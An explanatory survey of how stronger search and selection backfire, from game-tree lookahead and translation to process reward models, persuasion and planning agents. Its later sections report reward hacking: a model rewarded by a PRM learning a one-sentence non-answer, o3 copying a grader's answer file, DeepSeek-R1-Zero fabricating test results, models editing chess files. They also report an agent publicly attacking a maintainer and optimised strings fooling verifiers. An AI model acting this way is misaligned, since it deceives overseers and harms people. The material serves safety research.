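Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of many trials instead of passing a single highest or lowest score up the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of artificial games, called critical win-loss games, to test whether it could suffer from the same pathology. Every position in these games is a win for one side. A player in a losing position has only losing moves, while a player in a winning position has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with probability γ, the critical rate. No move can be a mistake when γ = 0, and every winning position has exactly one right move when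 γ = 1.

They proved that UCT, the usual form of MCTS, is pathological at γ = 1 if its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of iterations. This holds even if the heuristic evaluates every position perfectly. The condition is extreme, since for 10,000 iterations c must be at least 233,000, while the results of the search lie between 0 and 1. With c this large, the bonus for rarely visited positions outweighs the results, so the program explores the tree level by level regardless of what it finds.

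A game with two moves per position shows why this is harmful. Suppose the program is to move in a winning position, and the heuristic correctly gives 1 to positions the program can win and 0 to the rest. The right move leads to a position worth 1 and the wrong move to one worth 0, so a one-ply search chooses correctly. One ply deeper, all the positions that follow the right move are worth 1, but so are half of those that follow the wrong move, because the opponent may also make a mistake. At the next level, the share of positions worth 1 is 1/2 after the right move and 1/4 after the wrong one, and at the level after that, the shares are 3/4 and 5/8.

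The gap between the two moves halves at every level, while the number of positions doubles, so the deepest levels dominate the averages. Over ten levels, the right move's average is only about 0.01 higher than the wrong move's. Exploring the bottom level unevenly can easily reverse a difference this small.

Nguyen and Ramanujan found the pathology experimentally at much lower values of c than the theorem requires. They generated 500 games, each 50 plies deep, for every combination of settings. To imitate a realistic heuristic, they drew scores from the chess program Stockfish's evaluations of won and lost positions. They compared how often UCT chose the correct move after 10 iterations and after up to 100,000. At γ = 1, extra search reduced accuracy regardless of the branching factor, the exploration constant and the heuristic. At γ = 0.9, it reduced accuracy mainly when positions had many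 moves and exploration was strong. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Ordinary minimax search was also vulnerable in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. The pathology occurred even though the heuristic had many distinct values, which Nau and colleagues' account would suggest should prevent it. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's games, but those games had to be small enough to fit in memory. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting UCT's performance against the search budget before relying on it.

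### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess has many positions in which most moves are mistakes. When Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates with Stockfish, 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9. Their method may overestimate this share because it ignored draws and counted any evaluation above zero as a win. A move that turned a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage therefore counted as losing the game.

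The critical rate also varies within a game of chess. In positions 36 plies into the game, most rates were either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A search therefore passes through large regions where nearly every move preserves the result and the values cluster as they do in Beal's king-and-pawn ending. The artificial games have no such regions when γ is high, because γ is the same everywhere. If chess evaluations also become more reliable as the game nears its end, Luštrek and colleagues' explanation applies too.

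Nau and colleagues tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle. All three games, including chess, showed the pathology in some situations, where looking further ahead was counterproductive. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test whether UCT shows the pathology in real games.

Route planners can also suffer from this pathology if they have to act before their search is complete. A character in a real-time strategy game, for example, may have to start walking before A* could finish, so the planner searches a few steps ahead and relies on the heuristic beyond that. *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (Bulitko, Li and colleagues, 2003) showed that looking further ahead does not always improve such choices. *Thinking Too Much*, a later study, calls the pathology a practical problem in pathfinding. It also cites conflicting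 advice about which heuristics prevent it. Admissible and consistent heuristics did so in small artificial trees, but in the 8-puzzle, heuristics that overestimate the remaining cost did.

### Empty translations

In machine translation, incomplete search hid the evaluator's errors. The neural translation systems of the late 2010s wrote a translation one word or word fragment at a time. They scored each translation by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its pieces, and used beam search to look for the highest-scoring one. Such a system can make a search error, where it misses the highest-scoring translation, or a model error, where it scores a worse translation above a better one.

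Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two kinds of error by building a search that makes no search errors. Their program started from the translation that beam search had found and abandoned any partial translation that scored below the best complete one. This was safe because every added word multiplies the score by a number below 1, so no continuation could score higher than the partial translation it extended. A* can trust an admissible heuristic for the same reason, since no continuation can do better than the heuristic's estimate.

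The test used 2,169 sentences, translated from English into German. BLEU measures translation quality by overlap with a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Highest-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one partial translation kept) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (10 kept) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

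For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to a translation with no words at all. The score is a product of probabilities, which favours short outputs. If a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the product is about 0.0008. An empty translation scores higher if the model gives a probability of just 0.001 to ending immediately. Beam search usually avoids this outcome by accident. A beam of 10 keeps only the ten most probable options at the first step, so it drops the empty translation if ten opening words have probabilities above 0.001.

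Wider beams reduced search errors, but the translations became too short and BLEU fell. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that BLEU peaked at a beam size of 10. Stronger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. With a larger, highly optimised model, the translation that the model scored highest was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

Further tests showed that the model erred mostly when comparing translations of different lengths. On a subset of the sentences, beam search scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search also scored 37.0 when Stahlberg and Byrne restricted it to translations of the same length as beam search's, and 37.9 when they restricted it to the length of the human translation. The model therefore ranked translations of equal length well enough for exact search to do no harm. Dividing the model's score for each translation by its length, a common remedy,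 brought exact search to 36.4, slightly below beam search.

*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an example of such a ranking. Among the ten highest-scoring translations of one sentence, the empty one came first and the best one tenth. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of the time needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which means that improving only the search would have made the systems worse.

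### Verifier-guided search on mathematics problems

Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal in language-model reasoning. They compared verifier-guided beam search with repeated sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The test problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from MATH. To see how well the verifiers worked on unfamiliar problems, they also left level 4 or level 5 of MATH out of the training data and tested on the missing level.

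The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions.

| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
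| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search beat repeated sampling in every row with one solution and lost to it in every row with 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at only four solutions. On GSM8K, beam search trailed by less at 32 solutions, about 10 points with the OVM and 5 with the PRM. The losses were generally larger on harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with, and larger still on levels the verifier had not seen in training.

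With a single solution, search helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with Snell, Lee and colleagues' *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), which helped draw attention to spending more computation on each answer.

Repeated sampling's lead over beam search at 32 solutions would stay the same or grow if it could generate as much text as beam search, because extra samples never reduce coverage.

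### Discarding every valid path

Beam search cannot reach the right answer once it has deleted every partial solution that could lead there. This risk grows with each round of deletion. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one such partial solution, the chance that one remains is 60% after ten rounds and 21% after thirty.

Yu and colleagues measured how often this happened in OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if the model could reach the correct answer from it, which they tested by having the model finish each one 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH. They attributed a failed search to generation if some step produced no valid candidates, and to selection if the verifier discarded all the valid candidates at a step. Selection accounted for between 77.1% and 88.6% of the failed searches, depending on the model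 and the problems.

These percentages may overstate how many failures the verifier causes. Suppose that all 64 candidates are equally good and that the model can finish each correctly 1% of the time. With 16 attempts per candidate, at least one of the 64 will almost certainly count as valid. The 8 that the verifier keeps receive 128 attempts in total, and there is a 28% chance that all of them fail. The step would then count as a selection failure, although no other choice would have had better odds.

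Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence against the verifier. It replaced strict ranking with a lottery in which candidates with higher scores were more likely to survive. At the most random setting, where scores between 0 and 1 barely affected the odds, the search kept a valid candidate more often than when it followed the OVM's ranking. The rate improved by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both of the levels left out of training. If the candidates had been equally good, the lottery would have done no better than the ranking. The lottery may have done better because the candidates the OVM scores highest resemble one another and share the same mistake, whereas a lottery selects a more varied set.

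Generating more candidates did not solve the problem. In a separate test of the first step, as the number of candidates increased to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifiers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Searches failed most often when valid candidates were scarce.

Yu and colleagues also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result with the same verifier. Using this score alone kept a valid candidate more often than scoring the partial solution did, but by only 1.7 points on MATH. They measured how both remedies affected individual steps, not the final coverage of a search.

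### Coverage and the final choice

Coverage doesn't measure errors in choosing which solution to return, and this favours repeated sampling. Suppose that on each of two problems, repeated sampling produces 3 correct solutions out of 32, while beam search produces 32 correct solutions to one problem and none to the other. Repeated sampling has 100% coverage and beam search has 50%. If the system then returns a solution at random, repeated sampling is right about 9% of the time and beam search 50%.

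Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied coverage, not the accuracy of a final choice. Their result applies directly where an exact checker can test every solution. For a system that must return one unchecked answer, the result shows that beam search missed solutions to many problems that sampling could have solved, but it doesn't show which method would give the user more correct answers.

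The size of the deficits may also depend on the verifiers, which were weak by later standards, especially the PRMs. Yu and colleagues suspected that noisy and missing labels in Math-Shepherd, the PRMs' training dataset, had harmed the results. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a PRM trained on the same dataset with newer ones in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The Math-Shepherd PRM correctly judged 18% of flawed solutions to MATH problems, compared with 68% for the strongest newer one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

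Xie and colleagues then used ten PRMs for best-of-8 selection on four mathematics benchmarks, with answers from a model of 14 billion parameters. These are the average results:

| Method | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One answer, taking the likeliest word at each point | 72.7% |
| Best-of-8 with the Math-Shepherd PRM | 71.9% |
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 75.8% |
| Best-of-8 with the strongest PRM | 76.1% |
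| Coverage of the 8 answers | 81.8% |

Choosing among eight answers with the Math-Shepherd PRM gave slightly worse results than generating a single answer. The strongest PRM avoided that loss, but it beat a majority vote by only 0.3 points and achieved little more than a third of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given.

Better labels accounted for much of the difference between PRMs. Xie and colleagues used a language model to detect wrong steps that automatic labelling had marked as good because a later step corrected them. They then used the PRM's predictions to revise labels that differed strongly from them. With the same 128,000 training solutions, the best-of-8 result rose from 71.5% to 75.9%. Best-of-8 scores only complete solutions, so the experiment does not test whether a stronger PRM would also stop beam search from deleting every valid path.

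## How search finds reasoning that convinces without being correct

Few evaluators check every inference in a long solution. Verifiers and people both respond partly to signs of good reasoning, such as clear steps, relevant facts and consistent notation. Correct solutions usually have these signs, but some wrong ones do too, and a search that selects for the signs will find those wrong solutions. This happens even if nothing in the system intends to deceive anyone, though some models may also conceal their intentions.

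### Selection removes the obvious errors

Suppose each answer a model writes to a hard question has a 10% chance of being correct. About 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones look convincing, and the evaluator gives every convincing answer the same high score. Best-of-16 has a 99% chance of generating at least one convincing answer, and it then returns a convincing one at random. On average, 100 answers include 27 convincing ones, of which 9 are correct and 18 are wrong, so the returned answer is correct about a third of the time.

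Selection has more than tripled the accuracy, but it has also made the errors harder to spot. A reader who looked for the same signs as the evaluator would have spotted 80% of the wrong answers before selection and would spot almost none afterwards. The share of outputs that are both wrong and convincing has risen from 18% to about 66%. A developer who spot-checked the outputs for those signs would conclude that the system is nearly always right.

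### What changes a verifier's score

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of a solution process reward models (PRMs) respond to by editing mathematical solutions and measuring how the scores changed. The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the errors. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the logic or the link between the solution and the question. The table gives the average change in score for two PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

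| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add redundant words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove redundant words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

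Both PRMs correctly gave similar scores when only the wording of a solution changed, but neither reliably lowered its score when the logic was broken. Adding a false assumption to a solution lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen PRM did better on average, but it gave some of these solutions scores near zero and left the scores of many others almost unchanged. It also scored solutions nearly as highly when the question was removed from its input.

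Tiwari and colleagues report conflicting results for the unrelated questions. They write that the Skywork PRM usually detects the substitution and the Qwen PRM mostly misses it, but the average scores they report drop more for Qwen. Some of the unchanged scores may also not be mistakes, because ProcessBench includes flawed solutions, whose scores may already have been too low to fall much further.

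The PRMs check some aspects of the logic but miss others, and the gaps differ from one PRM to the next. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution exactly as fluent as before, yet it lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by 0.85. The paper's conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency rather than verify reasoning therefore goes further than the table supports.

### Attacking the verifier directly

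Tiwari and colleagues then tested how easily an optimiser could exploit these gaps. Using each PRM's internal calculations, they searched for short strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition problems. For the smallest PRM, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best string raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average score of eight other flawed solutions, which the optimiser had not used, from 0.31 to 0.92. The string added no mathematics, and such strings consisted mostly of connecting words and formatting.

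The attack was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, with a gain of at most 0.07 on the unused solutions. On the Qwen PRM, scores for the first eight solutions fell and scores for the others barely changed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to how the Qwen PRM combines step scores. It gives a solution the score of its weakest step, so a string that improves one step may lower the overall score by harming another. The Skywork PRMs use only the last step's score. An effective string may still exist for the Qwen PRM, since the test used only one optimiser on a few solutions.

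### Training a model on the verifier's scores

The Qwen PRM resisted direct attack, but that did not protect it when Tiwari and colleagues used it for training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning, with a PRM's score as the only reward. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. In their summary, they report PRM scores above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but this combines results from two quite different runs.

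With the small Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The trained model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The scoring rule, which may have blocked the direct attack, rates a solution by its weakest step. The model's one-sentence answer contains no errors, so it received the maximum score.

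To separate style from content in the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The untrained model scored 0.246 on average and the trained model scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. The wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% does not show that the reasoning improved, because rephrasing also preserves bad mathematics.

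The untrained model could solve hardly any of these problems, so it was difficult to raise the score by solving more of them. A stronger model or easier problems might have given a less extreme result.

### Wrong steps that get too much credit

The data used to train PRMs may explain part of the problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRM800K, a widely used dataset, 73.1% of individual steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. Wrong solutions often contain many valid steps, so a PRM that learns to label each step separately is trained mostly on correct ones and tends to accept wrong steps that look plausible. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, the Qwen PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Another PRM, GenPRM-7B, accepted only 26% of the wrong steps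 but rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

False acceptances do more damage to a search than false rejections. Agrawal and colleagues proved this for best-of-N with an evaluator that only accepts or rejects answers. Let p be the share of correct answers in the base distribution and α the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. If it accepts every correct answer, then as N grows,

chance that the returned answer is correct → p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

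With p = 0.1, the limit is 36% when α = 0.2 and 92% when α = 0.01. More samples cannot raise this limit, because they add wrong answers that the evaluator accepts along with correct ones. An evaluator that rejects half of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one has a limit of 100%, though it needs more samples to approach that limit.

The limit is lower still if the evaluator also rejects some correct answers. In the example with 16 answers, α was 0.2 and a tenth of the correct answers looked unconvincing, so the returned answer was correct 33% of the time instead of 36%.

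Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, a training method called PRISM, uses comparisons instead of separate labels. It gives the PRM two candidates for the next step of the same partial solution, one right and one wrong, and minimises

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(score of right step − score of wrong step)) )

The loss is large when the wrong step scores higher than the right one, and it shrinks as the right step's relative score rises. PRISM creates more wrong candidates without new human labels by presenting later steps from the same solution too early. Such a step may be true and relevant, but it does not yet follow from the steps before it.

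On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy by up to 22% in beam search and up to 33% in best-of-N. A small language model trained with the modified PRM scored 42.5% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original PRM. It did slightly worse than that model on two of the other five benchmarks.

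A search can still find many errors to exploit in a PRM that accepts almost half of all wrong steps. PRISM also discards the training pairs on which the PRM is most mistaken, those where it already scores the wrong step higher, because they make learning unstable.

### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to train the PRM on errors designed to fool it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains the PRM against a generator, which tries to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM will accept. The generator receives a reward of +1 if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for each correct judgement and −1 for each mistake. As the PRM improves, the generator has to find subtler errors.

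In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later in training, it took an unweighted average of probabilities when it needed a weighted one. Static training data would not have adapted to the PRM in this way.

Juneja and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier PRM, although a plain average of the scores they list gives about 2.3. They also used their PRM to train a 12-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on a sample of MATH problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%. Training on whether the final answer was correct raised it only to 80.0%. This is the opposite of Tiwari and colleagues' result, but this model was larger and could already solve most of the problems, so the better PRM may not fully explain the difference.

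The PRM still missed some errors, particularly when a solution applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such errors. The method also depends on an automatic check that compares the generator's step with a reference solution to decide whether the step is wrong. If the check mislabels a valid alternative as an error, the PRM learns from an incorrect label.

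### Human judges and the dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this made wrong answers harder for people to spot. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and they answered questions about long passages and wrote short programs.

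For the first task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the second, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Training increased the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

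| Task | Source of the reward in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of those but contained an obvious error.

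These results are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a post presenting the same critique, they say they do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

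If the critics are right, the experiments may still show that a badly flawed reward can produce misleading answers, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF does. In a control experiment consistent with this reading, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

### Choosing replies that persuade

Political conversations test selection more directly, because a system can choose each reply by how much it is likely to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

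Using 56,283 of these conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the system used best-of-N selection, drafting at least 12 replies and sending the one with the highest predicted shift. With two open Llama models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points in persuasion, perhaps because their drafts varied less.

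The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Conversations changed more minds when they contained more factual claims, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. Telling a model to use fabricated information produced more false claims but no more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training methods. Conversations with this combination contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

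A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests why people do not correct for this. It compared language models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' advantage over debaters who had also received coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, which cut the models' claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

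Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, but a search that scores replies by their immediate effect would not account for that.

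The newer study did not select among drafts, so it shows what people respond to but doesn't measure the added effect of selection. Participants were also giving opinions on policy rather than checking whether each claim was true, and someone whose task is to find errors would probably notice more of them.

### Debate as a check on persuasion

In all these experiments, the judge heard only one side. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Selecting persuasive arguments might help the judge in this setting if it strengthens the case for the right answer more than the case for the wrong one.

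*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested how debaters' persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy. Two language models read a passage and argued for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge could not see the passage. The debaters were made more persuasive partly through best-of-N, which kept the argument that a model predicted the judge would find most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Overall, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

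Selection for persuasiveness helped here but reduced accuracy in the political conversations, perhaps because a false claim is less useful when an opponent can expose it. But the task also suited debate, because one of the two answers was correct, the passage contained the evidence for it, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Judges have fewer such checks on a long technical argument.

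### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a mistake, but neither side can say where it is, even though the honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine only one step. If the honest debater has to guess which step is wrong, the judge finds the error 1% of the time. The judge could instead reject any argument the other side calls flawed, but then a dishonest debater could defeat every sound argument by calling it flawed. A search for persuasive arguments would favour obfuscated ones whenever they win, even if the model producing them did not know where the mistake was.

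Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover breaks that claim down in the same way, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to check.

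The estimator can therefore answer the 100-step argument without finding the flaw, by giving each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. A prover that does not know which step is wrong cannot reliably show that any of the estimates is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

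The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that they are all true from 37% to 90%. The estimator may be unable to tell these two cases apart, so an honest prover with a long but sound chain of reasoning could lose. To win, it needs a more robust argument for the same conclusion, such as one that draws on several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may have no such argument. The proof also assumes that the human judge is right about the simple claims at the end, where a persuasive error could still get through.

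## How planning agents arrive at harmful means

A planning agent, which chooses a series of actions and carries them out, can do harm without any error like a verifier accepting a false proof, because its evaluator may measure exactly what the designers specified. The harm arises because the designers left things out of the score and the search can find many ways to raise it, some of them harmful.

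### Harm that costs the planner nothing

Suppose a delivery planner minimises driving time. One route stays on the road and takes 20 minutes. Another takes 19 minutes but crosses a field and destroys €5,000 worth of crops. The planner chooses the route across the field. It would do the same to save one second, or if the crops were worth ten times as much, because the damage has a weight of zero in its calculation. Damage doesn't count in a route's favour either, so the planner would stay on the road if that were faster.

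The number of harmful plans therefore matters less than whether they score well. If one plan in 200 is harmful and harm is unrelated to speed, the fastest plan has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful, no matter how many plans the search compares. In practice, harmful plans are often faster, since many rules exist to stop people from saving time at someone else's expense.

Suppose instead that one plan in 200 is a harmful shortcut that beats every harmless plan. A search that compares 10 plans finds such a shortcut about 5% of the time. The chance rises to 39% with 100 plans and 99% with 1,000. Designers who try the 10-plan search a few times might see nothing wrong, but the 1,000-plan search would do harm on almost every run. The winning plan here really is the fastest, unlike the overrated answers that best-of-N selects.

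Giving a planner more kinds of action also gives it more harmful ways to reach its goal. A route planner can use only the roads on its map, which its designers can inspect. Minimizing driving time is a reasonable objective only if the van can't leave the road. A language-model agent with a command line can delete files, send emails or open a forgotten document. Designers can add penalties or bans only for the harms they foresee.

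### Side effects, exploited scores and instrumental steps

Harmful plans differ in what the harm contributes to the score:

- A side effect is harm that the plan causes but does not need. The van would arrive just as early if the crops somehow survived.
- Specification gaming, or reward hacking, earns a high score without achieving what the designers wanted the score to measure. If the clock stops when the system records a parcel as delivered, the fastest plan is to record every parcel as delivered before leaving the depot.
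- An instrumental step earns nothing by itself but makes later steps easier. Gaining access, money or information often works this way.

The standard test of side effects is a small puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of simple environments for testing learning agents. The shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which the agent can never retrieve it. The reward depends only on the steps taken and reaching the goal, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, also accounts for what happens to the box. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote tasks from this set as text to test language models on them.

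Instrumental steps become more attractive as a planner looks further ahead. Suppose a pass to a private road takes 30 minutes to obtain and saves 3 minutes per delivery. A planner that considers one delivery at a time will never get the pass, but one that plans 50 deliveries together saves two hours overall by getting it. The pass helps with almost any destination, so planners with different goals would all acquire it. If stealing a pass takes 5 minutes instead of 30, a planner that counts only time will steal one.

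Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that took a harmful instrumental step outside any test. The agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the volunteer who maintained the library rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The plan depended on harming the maintainer, because the harm was the means of getting the change accepted.

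### A crashed opponent, a looping boat and a chess engine

Specification gaming is much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes an example from a student project on five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe with an unlimited board. The student used an evolutionary algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps and varies the best-scoring programs. It produced a player that won by default because it requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. Longterm Wiki mentions another well-known case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in loops collecting points instead of racing.

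Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, studied this question in language models in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them, and gave them command-line access to the computer running the game. Some models edited the game's files instead of playing on. In the first results, from February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview tried something like this in 37% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview won this way, in about 6% of its games.

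GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that the design forces a choice between losing and cheating. The rates therefore show how models behave when they cannot win fairly, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary work. A model might also read an instruction to win as permission to use any available means.

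### When cheating is the shorter route

In most work, an honest solution exists but takes more effort than a shortcut. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built tasks like this, in which agents process data or repair programs in several steps. The instructions mention neither monitoring nor cheating. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a large log file, which took about eight commands to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two. It listed the contents of the folder, noticed a file meant for the grader that held the answers, and copied them.

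In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a statistical model. It worked out that the checker would not open the trained model, so it invented plausible test results and submitted an empty file in place of the model. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the episodes. The models often treated the shortcut as a way to solve the problem rather than as a violation.

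Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which is consistent with shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest solutions get longer. Limiting the actions available to the same models, for example by blocking access to the grader's files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, without reducing task success.

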